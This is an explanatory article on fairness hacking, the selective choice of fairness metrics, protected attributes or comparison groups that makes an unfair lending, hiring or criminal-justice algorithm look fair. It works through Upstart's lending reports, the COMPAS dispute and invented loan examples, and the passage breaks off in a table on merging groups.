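# Fairness hacking: how an unfair algorithm can be presented as fair

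## What fairness hacking is and how fairness is measured

Fairness hacking is the practice of choosing what to measure or report so that an unfair algorithm appears fair, or a fair one unfair. The term comes from machine learning research and mostly concerns algorithms that decide, or help people decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. To check such an algorithm, an auditor sorts people by race, sex or some other trait, computes a statistic for each group, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and compares the results. Many statistics could be used, and Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, cite a survey that listed 20 definitions of fairness for yes/no predictions alone. The definitions often give conflicting results for the same algorithm, so whoever chooses the definition has some influence over whether the algorithm is judged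 fair.

### One lender, two comparisons

Upstart, an American company, runs a lending platform on which a machine-learning model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. Banks use the estimate to make lending decisions. According to Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report*, the model could approve 52% more Black applicants than a "more traditional" model, at annual interest rates 32% lower. The increase in approvals was 46% for Hispanic applicants and 41% for applicants as a whole. Upstart says it built the traditional model itself, with seven inputs, trained it on loans from its own platform, and simulated both models' decisions for everyone who applied in 2025. The company does not collect applicants' race, so it estimated race from surname and location.

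All of this may well be correct, but the comparison is between one model and another. It doesn't show how Black applicants fare relative to white applicants, which most readers would expect a claim about racial fairness to cover. As an invented example, suppose a traditional model approves 25 of every 100 Black applicants and 40 of every 100 white applicants, and a new model approves 38 and 56. The new model approves 52% more Black applicants than the old one, but still approves them at only 68% of the white rate.

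The law firm Relman Colfax compared the groups directly as independent monitor under a 2020 agreement between Upstart and two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reported that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The firm treated a gap as large enough to matter if the rate fell below 90%. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but stayed above that line. The firm found some gaps in prices, but none that reached its threshold, and repeated this finding in its final report under the same title (2024).

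Relman Colfax wrote that such gaps do not by themselves demonstrate a violation of fair-lending law and that, in its experience, they are common in credit models. It also credited Upstart with unusual openness about its data. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" with roots in decades of racial inequity and said its model is among the fairest on the market. The monitor tested versions of the model from 2021 and 2022, so its finding does not show how the 2025 version treats the two groups. Upstart's own comparison does not show this either. The company has nonetheless continued to use that comparison. In a letter to US bank regulators seven months after the monitor's final report, Upstart (2024) put the gain for Black applicants at 116%, using data from 2023.

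The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had earlier published results based on the same benchmark on its website. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported results from Upstart showing 27% more approvals than under a traditional model and no disparities that called for further fair-lending analysis. The fair-lending test checked whether the new model produced greater disparities than the traditional one, so a model could pass while reproducing all of the traditional model's inequality. The Bureau stated that it had not replicated the analyses.

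Even the monitor's direct comparison depended on which outcome was compared, because a lender can treat an applicant badly by refusing the loan or by charging more for it. Relman Colfax pointed out that a bank with a low ceiling on interest rates will probably refuse more of the applicants whom the model rates as risky, so the disparity appears in approvals. A bank with a high ceiling will approve many of the same people at high rates, so the disparity appears in pricing. An observer who looked only at approvals would think better of the bank with the high ceiling, even though the model's risk estimates are identical at both banks.

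### The four outcomes of a prediction

Checking a model for unfair treatment starts with a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) defines protected attributes as traits that "by fairness considerations should not affect the decision". Each attribute divides people into groups, such as young and old for age.

The examples from here on use an invented lender with 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 600 would repay a loan; in group B, 300 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the model is meant to predict, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%. The lender's first model, Model 1, predicts whether each applicant would repay, and the lender approves those predicted to repay. There are then four possible outcomes for each applicant.

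| Would the applicant repay? | Decision | Name of the outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approve | True positive (TP) | 480 | 240 |
| Yes | Refuse | False negative (FN) | 120 | 60 |
| No | Approve | False positive (FP) | 120 | 60 |
| No | Refuse | True negative (TN) | 280 | 640 |

A "positive" prediction means that the model predicts the outcome in question, whether or not that outcome is welcome. When a lender's model predicts repayment, a false positive is someone who gets a loan and then fails to repay it. When a court's model predicts new offences, a false positive is someone the model marks as dangerous who would not have reoffended. A high false positive rate therefore harms defendants, but its effect on borrowers is mixed, because they receive the money but are left with a debt they fail to repay.

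The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender can't know because it sees repayment only from the people it approved. In other fields, the recorded outcomes may be misleading. Buyl and De Bie give the example of policing, where the data record arrests but the model is supposed to predict crimes. If the police patrol one group more heavily, that group's arrests will overstate its share of the crimes. These problems affect every metric that needs the true outcome, including most of the metrics below.

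### The metrics and what they find in Model 1

Auditors combine the four counts into rates, and each fairness metric demands that some rate be equal across groups.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires it to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | Equal opportunity; equalized odds |
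| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 120/400 = 30% | 60/700 = 8.6% | Equalized odds |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | Predictive parity |

Statistical parity, which many writers call demographic parity, requires equal selection rates, meaning that each group gets the favourable decision equally often. Model 1 falls far short of this. Lawyers and regulators usually express the gap as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B this is 30/60, or 0.5. Relman Colfax used a closely related ratio for Upstart, with white applicants always as the comparison group. Model 1 would fail both Relman Colfax's threshold of 0.90 and the less strict "four-fifths" rule of thumb, 0.80, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring.

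Statistical parity is attractive because it can be measured without knowing who would repay, so a biased record of past outcomes cannot corrupt it. Critics object to it because it ignores who would repay. In the example, half as many people in group B would repay, so a lender who approved both groups equally often would have to refuse more good borrowers in A or make more bad loans in B. Whether the lender should do so depends on why the base rates differ, which statistical parity does not show.

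Equal opportunity requires a model to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group. Model 1 meets this requirement because it approves 80% of them in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. Model 1 fails this requirement because it approves 30% of them in group A and 8.6% in group B. Auditors often reduce equalized odds to one number. In *One Model Many Scores*, for instance, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern report the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, so 0 means perfect equality and 1 is the worst possible result. Model 1 has gaps of 0 and 0.214, so it scores 0.214.

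Predictive parity requires that, among the people the lender approves, the same share repays in each group. Model 1 passes because that share is 80% in both groups. This criterion is the closest to a bank's own interest, because meeting it means that an approval is worth the same amount of money whichever group the applicant belongs to.

The difference between equal opportunity and predictive parity is easy to lose in words and plain in symbols. Let Y be the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ the model's prediction and G the group. The three simplest criteria then require the following to be the same for every group g:

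- statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g)
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
- predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g)

The vertical bar means "given that". Equal opportunity uses the probability that a good borrower is approved, while predictive parity uses the probability that an approved applicant is a good borrower. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) traces statistical parity to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, and both equal opportunity and equalized odds to Hardt and colleagues in 2016.

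Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no. For scores, the counterpart of predictive parity is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. If applicants with a score of 70 repay 70% of the time in group A and 55% of the time in group B, the score overstates group B's chance of repaying. Under the plan Upstart agreed with the CFPB, if its model produced greater disparities than the traditional one, Upstart was to check whether applicants with similar predicted risk defaulted at the same rate across groups. Upstart now also tests separately whether its model overstates the risk of default for a protected group. Relman Colfax wanted a search for a less discriminatory model whenever approval rates differed too much, even if the predictions were acceptably accurate for every group. The firm was right to treat accuracy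 and approval rates separately, because a model can predict risk equally well in two groups and still approve one of them half as often, much as Model 1 does.

Model 1 satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but violates statistical parity and equalized odds. The lender could say that good borrowers have the same chance of a loan in both groups and that its approvals are equally reliable in both, while a critic could say that the lender approves group A twice as often as group B. All of these statements come from the same eight numbers. A third party might add that the model makes the wrong decision for 24% of applicants in A and 12% in B, which suggests that group A is the one with a grievance. Buyl and De Bie explain that when base rates differ, statistical parity and equalized odds can both hold only in trivial cases, so a better model could not simply resolve the conflict.

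All of these metrics compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that any two people who are alike in the relevant respects get similar decisions. This standard is more demanding and harder to apply, because someone must first decide which respects are relevant, so auditors mostly use group metrics.

### From p-hacking to fairness hacking

Long before machine learning, people knew that correct calculations could mislead when reported selectively. Scientists commonly call a result "significant" if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 5%. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines it broadly, as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one, and credits De Groot with first describing it, as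 a problem of multiple testing and selective reporting. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives an example in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*. A team looks for a link between two mental abilities and has four ways to measure one of them. If no link exists and the tests are independent, the chance that all four correctly show nothing is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 18.5%. Dropping awkward data points or splitting the sample by age or sex raises that chance further. The team then reports only the test that "worked". Its arithmetic is correct, but readers will misinterpret the p-value because they don't know about the other tests.

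Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, carried this over to algorithms and gave the practice its name. They distinguish two types.

Intra-metric hacking is the form of fairness hacking that more closely resembles p-hacking. The analyst keeps one metric and adds or drops protected attributes until the result is favourable. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, gave each of them 1,000 yes/no attributes at random, and assumed an unbiased algorithm that was right 75% of the time. By chance alone, some attributes showed a sizeable gap between the groups and others showed none, so an analyst could choose attributes that made the algorithm look either unfair or fair. A thousand attributes is far more than any auditor would consider. The problem is smaller with fewer attributes but doesn't disappear, and small samples make it worse because averages over few people vary more.

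Inter-metric hacking means trying several fairness metrics and reporting only a favourable one. The lender who publishes Model 1's true positive rates but not its selection rates would be doing this if it had looked at both. Meding and Hagendorff found the same opportunity in real data. They trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much health care people use, and compared Black and white patients on 12 metrics. Four indicated a bias against white patients and eight a bias against Black patients. These counts don't settle which group the model is biased against, because some of the metrics overlap. The list includes both false positives and true negatives, for example, and since the false positive rate and the true negative rate always add up to 100%, a gap in one means an equal and opposite gap in the other. Still, an analyst with a preferred answer could have found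 a metric to support it.

Inter-metric hacking is less like p-hacking than its name suggests. Statistics has rules about which test suits which data, so a p-hacker who switches tests can be caught using the wrong one. It has no rule for preferring predictive parity to statistical parity. Meding and Hagendorff note that both are equally valid from a purely statistical point of view; the reasons for choosing one are moral and depend on what the decision is for. More data will not help either. A gap that arises by chance shrinks as the sample grows, but Model 1 would show the same pattern of passes and failures with a million applicants in each group.

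The two practices also differ in what the hacker hopes to find. A p-hacking scientist wants a significant difference, because journals publish those, while a company selling a model usually wants to find no significant difference between groups. A critic of the company may want the opposite, so the definition of fairness hacking has to cover both cases. The company's aim matters because the standard defences against p-hacking guard against false alarms, not missed differences. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In the medical data, Meding and Hagendorff measured a gap of 12.1 percentage points in true positive rates between the racial groups. Without correction, the gap was significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After correction for all 134 attributes in the analysis, the interval ran from −9.3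 to 33.4 points, which includes zero, so the gap was no longer significant.

Meding and Hagendorff offer this as a reason to correct, which is valid if the concern is that someone will search until they find a spurious bias. But the correction also helps an analyst who hopes to find no bias. The gap is still 12.1 points, and there is just too little data to rule out chance by the stricter standard. Readers need to see the size of the gap and the width of the interval to tell this result apart from good evidence that the groups fare alike, because "not significant" could describe either.

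Simson and colleagues have since extended the term to cases where an analyst keeps the same metric but changes how the evaluation applies it, which they showed can give the same model a very different score. This wider usage seems right, since both practices mislead the reader of the final score in the same way. The scope of an evaluation can matter a great deal even when there is no sign of hacking. HireVue (2021), which sells recruitment software, announced an outside audit with the quotation that its "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) shows that the auditors had examined pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires, so the quotation is not evidence about any other product.

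A related term, "discrimination hacking" or d-hacking, concerns the choice of model. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, use it for selecting a model because it looks fair on one sample when it is not fair in general. This can happen even when the metric and the groups are well chosen, because among many candidate models, some will look fair on a given set of test data by luck, much as one of Bishop's four tests may come out significant by luck. American discrimination law gives firms a good reason to search for fairer models, because a model that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the business as well. A firm can therefore d-hack while trying in good faith to comply, and Black and colleagues say the practice may be deliberate or inadvertent.

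Meding and Hagendorff do not count trading some fairness for accuracy, or the reverse, as fairness hacking. A lender who makes that trade openly may be wrong, but has not misreported anything. Fairness hacking also differs from fraud, such as giving an auditor falsified evidence, because it reports true figures selectively. Scientists make a similar distinction. *Can I trust this paper?*, a guide to reading research critically, treats tampering with data and analysing it too flexibly as separate problems, and a reader who has ruled out tampering still has to ask how many analyses were run before the published one.

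## Choosing the metric after seeing the results

A lender that computed four metrics and published only the best one may be accused of inter-metric hacking. It can reasonably respond that mathematicians have proved that when base rates differ, a model can satisfy every criterion only in special cases. Some gaps are therefore unavoidable, and the lender shouldn't be blamed for them. But the proofs rule out only particular combinations of criteria, so the lender can't use them to justify every gap.

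### One equation links the metrics

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to a single equation, which takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so pN of them have the outcome. The model correctly identifies a share of these people equal to the true positive rate, which gives TPR × pN true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

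FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For Model 1, the equation gives the rates already calculated from the counts:

- group A: (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 30%
- group B: (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 8.6%

Model 1 has the same PPV and TPR in both groups, so only the first factor differs. That factor is 3.5 times as large in A as in B, so the false positive rate must be too. Retraining can't change that ratio while the lender insists on equal PPV and TPR. The lender could instead equalize the false positive rates and keep PPV at 80%, but it would then have to approve good borrowers in A at two-sevenths of the rate for good borrowers in B.

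Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that produce a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the outcome. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

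A short version of the argument follows from the geometry in Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), *On Fairness and Calibration*. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate. Let g be the average score of good borrowers and b that of bad borrowers, each the same in both groups. Then:

- group A: 0.6g + 0.4b = 0.6
- group B: 0.3g + 0.7b = 0.3

The only solution is g = 1 and b = 0, so every good borrower has a score of 100% and every bad borrower has a score of 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. For example, everybody could get the base rate as their score, which would meet all three fairness conditions but wouldn't help a lender tell good borrowers from bad ones.

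### Which criteria conflict

When base rates differ, these theorems leave a useful model only one possible pair of criteria from statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. People often remember the theorems as a rule that one can have two criteria out of three. Meding and Hagendorff, for example, write that at most two of the three can hold together, which is correct but may suggest that any two can.

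| Pair of criteria | Can both hold when base rates differ? | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes | Approve 200 good and 50 bad borrowers in each group |
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only if TPR equals FPR | Approve applicants by lottery |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only if PPV is 100% or 0% | Approve half the good borrowers in each group and no bad ones |
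| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes | Model 1 |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Yes | Approve 480 good and 60 bad borrowers in A, 240 good and 300 bad in B |

A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate unless TPR equals FPR. The table includes the lottery as an example of this exception, because it approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

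Even statistical parity and predictive parity, the one available pair, are compatible only if predictive parity is read narrowly, as a requirement that approvals be equally reliable in each group. Some writers also want refusals to be equally reliable, meaning that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. If both conditions hold and selection rates are equal, the base rates must be equal too. On this stricter reading, no two of the three criteria are compatible outside special cases.

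Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which of seven metrics could hold together for a range of unequal base rates, counting equalized odds as two metrics (equal TPR and equal FPR). Every pair could, but only five of the 35 sets of three could, and no set of four. One of the five is less useful than it sounds, because statistical parity, equal TPR and equal FPR can only hold together if the algorithm approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. Defrance and De Bie count this set as possible because the approval rate can still take many values.

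Model 1 passes three of the seven metrics: equal TPR, equal PPV and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. Its lender could truthfully advertise that the model passes as many as is generally mathematically possible. But any model that passes two of these three automatically passes the third, so the third pass is no additional evidence of fairness. The number of metrics a model passes depends heavily on which ones are on the list.

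### Using the theorem as an excuse

Suppose the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2. The decisions for group A stay the same. In group B, Model 2 approves only 120 applicants who would repay and 30 who would not.

| | Group A, both models | Group B, Model 1 | Group B, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| FPR | 30% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 80% |
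| Accuracy | 76% | 88% | 79% |

Good borrowers in group B are now half as likely to get a loan as good borrowers in group A (40% versus 80%). When a journalist asks about this, the lender replies that its model satisfies predictive parity, that base rates differ, and that error rates therefore cannot be equal across the groups. These statements are all true, but together they suggest that the gap was unavoidable. The lender could have avoided it, because Model 1 has the same PPV and no gap in TPR.

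The equation requires a gap in either TPR or FPR, but the gap doesn't have to be as large as Model 2's. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 increases the TPR gap from 0 to 40 percentage points and the FPR gap from 21.4 to 25.7. The lender also didn't have to choose between fairness and profit. Model 1 approves 150 applicants in B whom Model 2 refuses, and 120 of them would repay, which is the same repayment rate as among the people the lender already approves.

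A lender determined to defend Model 2 could also switch the metric to accuracy. Model 2 is correct for 76% of applicants in group A and 79% in group B, a gap of three points, while Model 1 has a gap of 12 points. Model 2 looks fairer by this metric, but its gap is smaller because it makes more mistakes about group B.

The case against the lender depends on Model 1 being available. In the example it is, because the lender had been using it. A real lender might have much less information about group B, and so might be unable to identify the extra good borrowers. Someone has to look for a better model to find out, because the theorem doesn't show whether one exists.

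### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County in Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. It compared the scores with arrests over the next two years, counting both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

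| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe answered that the test was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups (last row). In its reply to the company, ProPublica quotes Northpointe as calling the disparities "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. The company also said the inaccurate predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in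 a criminal justice agency".

ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants to be in the higher-risk category, but pointed out that COMPAS put 59% of them there, while only 51% went on to reoffend. It put 35% of white defendants in that category, while 39% reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how reliable a label is, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the wrong one. Which concern should count for more is a moral question, and Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on the context.

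The two perspectives are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in its own reply. It wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. Those figures are the percentages of non-reoffending defendants who were labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so ProPublica's sentence reverses the gap.

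Chouldechova illustrated the effect of the error rates with a sentencing rule that gives everyone labelled high-risk the longest penalty and everyone else the shortest. If the two penalties differed by ten days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 4.5 extra days, and white defendants who would not reoffend 2.3, even though the label is about equally reliable for both groups. If the label brought help instead, such as a place on a support programme, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

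Chouldechova also argued that since COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity and the base rates differed, some imbalance in the error rates had to exist. This is correct, but as with Model 2, it doesn't account for the whole gap. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the equation splits that ratio into three factors:

- 1.63 from the difference in base rates
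- 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants, which narrows the gap
- 1.38 from the difference in TPR, because COMPAS identified 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones

If COMPAS had identified 72% of white reoffenders too, at the same PPV, the white false positive rate would have been 32%. The gap in false positive rates would have been 12.5 points instead of 21.4, with no gap in TPR. So base rates alone did not force the pattern ProPublica found. The equation can't show whether anyone could have built such a tool from the information COMPAS had.

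Neither side's case depended much on where ProPublica drew the line between low and higher risk. Some critics thought the cutoff was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff she examined, and approximate predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and above.

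Data quality mattered more, and it affected the two sides unequally. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a data-processing error by ProPublica that left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica's error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. The predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the sample. If the error rates stay as they were, Chouldechova's equation implies that the overall PPV drops from 61% to about 52%.

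Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe "arguably, the most famous case of fairness hacking", but then write that they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. The evidence fits that caveat better. Each side preferred the metric that supported its conclusion, but readers could see both metrics. ProPublica published its data and the predictive values that its opponents would use, and Northpointe argued openly that the error rates were irrelevant.

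### How often metrics disagree

Outside such public disputes, readers usually see only the metric that the analyst chose, so it matters how much the other metrics might have differed. In an extreme case that Meding and Hagendorff simulated, a model's accuracy was 70 percentage points higher for one group than for the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Yet three of their metrics (average odds, base rates and statistical parity) showed no bias.

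For example, suppose the model is right 95% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, whether or not a person has the outcome. The true positive rates are then 95% and 25%, and the false positive rates are 5% and 75%. The average odds metric is the mean of the differences between the groups in these two rates. The differences are +70 and −70 points, so the metric is zero. Statistical parity also holds if half of each group has the outcome, because the model then selects 50% of each group. Base rates could not have revealed the problem because they describe the people, not the model.

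Average odds is a common way to reduce equalized odds to one number. Simson and colleagues instead use the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.70 for the same model. Two analysts could therefore both say they had tested for equalized odds, while one reported perfect equality and the other a severe violation.

The metrics disagree less dramatically on real data, as in the split over race in the medical spending survey. When Meding and Hagendorff compared widowed people with everyone else in that survey, two of the 12 metrics indicated bias against widowed people and ten indicated bias against everyone else.

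A company reporting that it has repaired an unfair model can also choose the metric after seeing the results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations of methods that adjust a trained model's decisions to make them fairer. For one model of student performance, a method aimed at equalized odds cut the equalized-odds gap by 64%, while a method aimed at statistical parity cut the gap in selection rates by only 9%. For a model trained on the medical spending survey, the reductions were 12% for equalized odds and 81% for statistical parity. In both cases, a company could claim its repair had worked by reporting only the metric with the larger reduction.

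The same evaluations show that the form of the metric also matters. On data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, a ratio comparing income groups fell from 2.78 to 0.97, where 1 is parity. The adjusted model reached parity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. On an agricultural dataset, the ratio came within 5% of parity while the difference in selection rates tripled. This can happen when the ratio compares two groups and the difference measures the widest gap among all groups.

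*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) likewise reports that different metrics led to conflicting verdicts on the same model and data, and that the verdicts changed with the decision threshold and the definition of the groups. It proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how far a set of metrics conflict. A high score would give readers a reason not to trust a single favourable result. But the index would be a poor measure of wrongdoing, because some disagreement is bound to occur when base rates differ, even for a model as defensible as Model 1.

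### When criteria can be reconciled

The theorems concern exact equality, which regulators and companies rarely demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) required only that the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs be close, and counted the combinations of rates that would qualify, using whole percentages. With exact equality, 3,640 combinations qualified, all of them for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, 199,314 did. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but with a tolerance of five points, many combinations qualified as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

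A sufficiently accurate model could bring even the lender's two groups, whose base rates differ by 30 points, within that tolerance. If PPV were 95% and TPR 80% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 6.3% and 1.8%, so the lender could not claim that a large gap was mathematically unavoidable.

A hacker can also exploit a tolerance set in percentage points. Suppose the lender approves 80 good and 20 bad borrowers in group A, and 40 good and 10 bad in group B. PPV is 80% and TPR 13.3% in both groups, and the false positive rates are 5% and 1.4%, so the groups are within five points of each other on all three metrics. The lender achieved this by refusing 87% of good borrowers. The false positive rate in A is still 3.5 times that in B, as the equation requires, but both rates are now so small that the difference looks harmless. Bell and colleagues found that fair solutions are often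 easier to find when fewer people can be selected, and attributed this to the higher PPV of a calibrated model when it selects fewer people. The lender's example shows that an analyst could get a similar effect without improving PPV.

Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks in five real data sets. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they could satisfy all three criteria however many people they selected. For results in a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they could not do so for any number of people. A small gap in base rates did not guarantee a solution. They found none for a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys. These tests were easier than real prediction, because the program that picked the people already knew their outcomes.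 A positive result means only that a suitable set of people exists, and a real model would still have to find them from the information on their application forms.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) reconciles calibration with equal error rates (equalized odds) in another way. It requires the score to be calibrated and the yes/no decisions based on the score to satisfy equalized odds.

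The lender could do this by keeping Model 1's decisions for group A and changing those for group B. In group B it would still approve 240 good borrowers, but it would approve 210 bad ones instead of 60, which it could do by adding some randomness to its decisions. TPR would then be 80% and FPR 30% in both groups. The lender then gives each applicant a score equal to the repayment rate of everyone in the same group who got the same decision. Approved applicants score 80% in A and 53% in B, and refused applicants score 30% in A and 11% in B. These scores are calibrated by construction, and a single cutoff of 50% reproduces the decisions in both groups.

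As a result, the lender makes 150 more bad loans to group B, and predictive parity no longer holds, since 80% of approved applicants repay in A and only 53% in B. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates require unequal predictive values when base rates differ. Their method also has limits that depend on the cutoff. If the lender required a score of at least 60%, it would refuse everyone in group B under this scheme.

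Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward County data and produced calibrated COMPAS scores that gave equal error rates for Black and white defendants at a cutoff of 54%. Calibration therefore did not make the disparity in COMPAS's error rates inevitable. A court might still hesitate to use the new scores, because the method adjusts them separately by race and partly at random.

In a second test, on American survey data, models predicted whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and bills. A lender using the most accurate model would have approved 79.5% of the more educated people who could pay and 66.1% of the less educated. After the adjustment, it would have approved 72.7% of both groups, and its losses would have been about 3% higher. Leaving out sensitive information such as demographic data, a common precaution, would have lowered the approval rates to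 60.3% and 51.8% and made the lender's losses 14% higher than with the most accurate model.

This approach works only when a fixed cutoff determines the decision. If people use the score itself, as when a judge weighs it along with other evidence, the conflict returns. Pleiss and colleagues found that a calibrated score can then meet only one further condition on errors, such as equal average scores for people without the outcome. They proved that the best way to meet it is to take the group for which the model predicts better, choose some of its members at random and replace their scores with the group's average. They thought most practitioners would object to withholding predictions at random, especially in health care or criminal justice.

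## Choosing the groups to compare

Every group metric depends on how the auditor divides people, so an unfair model can score well on a sensible metric if the auditor compares the wrong groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. A population is half black and half white, each race is half male and half female, and a classifier (a model that gives yes/no answers) accepts only black men and white women.

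| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier rejects every black woman and every white man, but it accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so an auditor who compares only races or only sexes finds no disparity. If half of each subgroup is qualified, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Parity across broad groups hides unequal treatment of subgroups within them. This can be intentional, but in their experiments standard machine-learning methods also produced similar violations on real data without anyone intending it.

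If the four subgroups are the same size and there is exact parity by both race and sex, any remaining gap must follow this crossed pattern. Black men must fare as well as white women, and black women as well as white men, but the gap between the two pairs can be as large as 100 points. Unequal subgroups allow other patterns. Buyl and De Bie cite evidence that, in practice, darker-skinned women often face the highest error rates in classification tasks.

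### Merging and dropping groups

An analyst can also hide a gap between two groups that everyone agrees to protect. Suppose an employer uses a model to select applicants for interview, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Asian | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Black | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Asian and black applicants merged | 500 | 240 | 48% |

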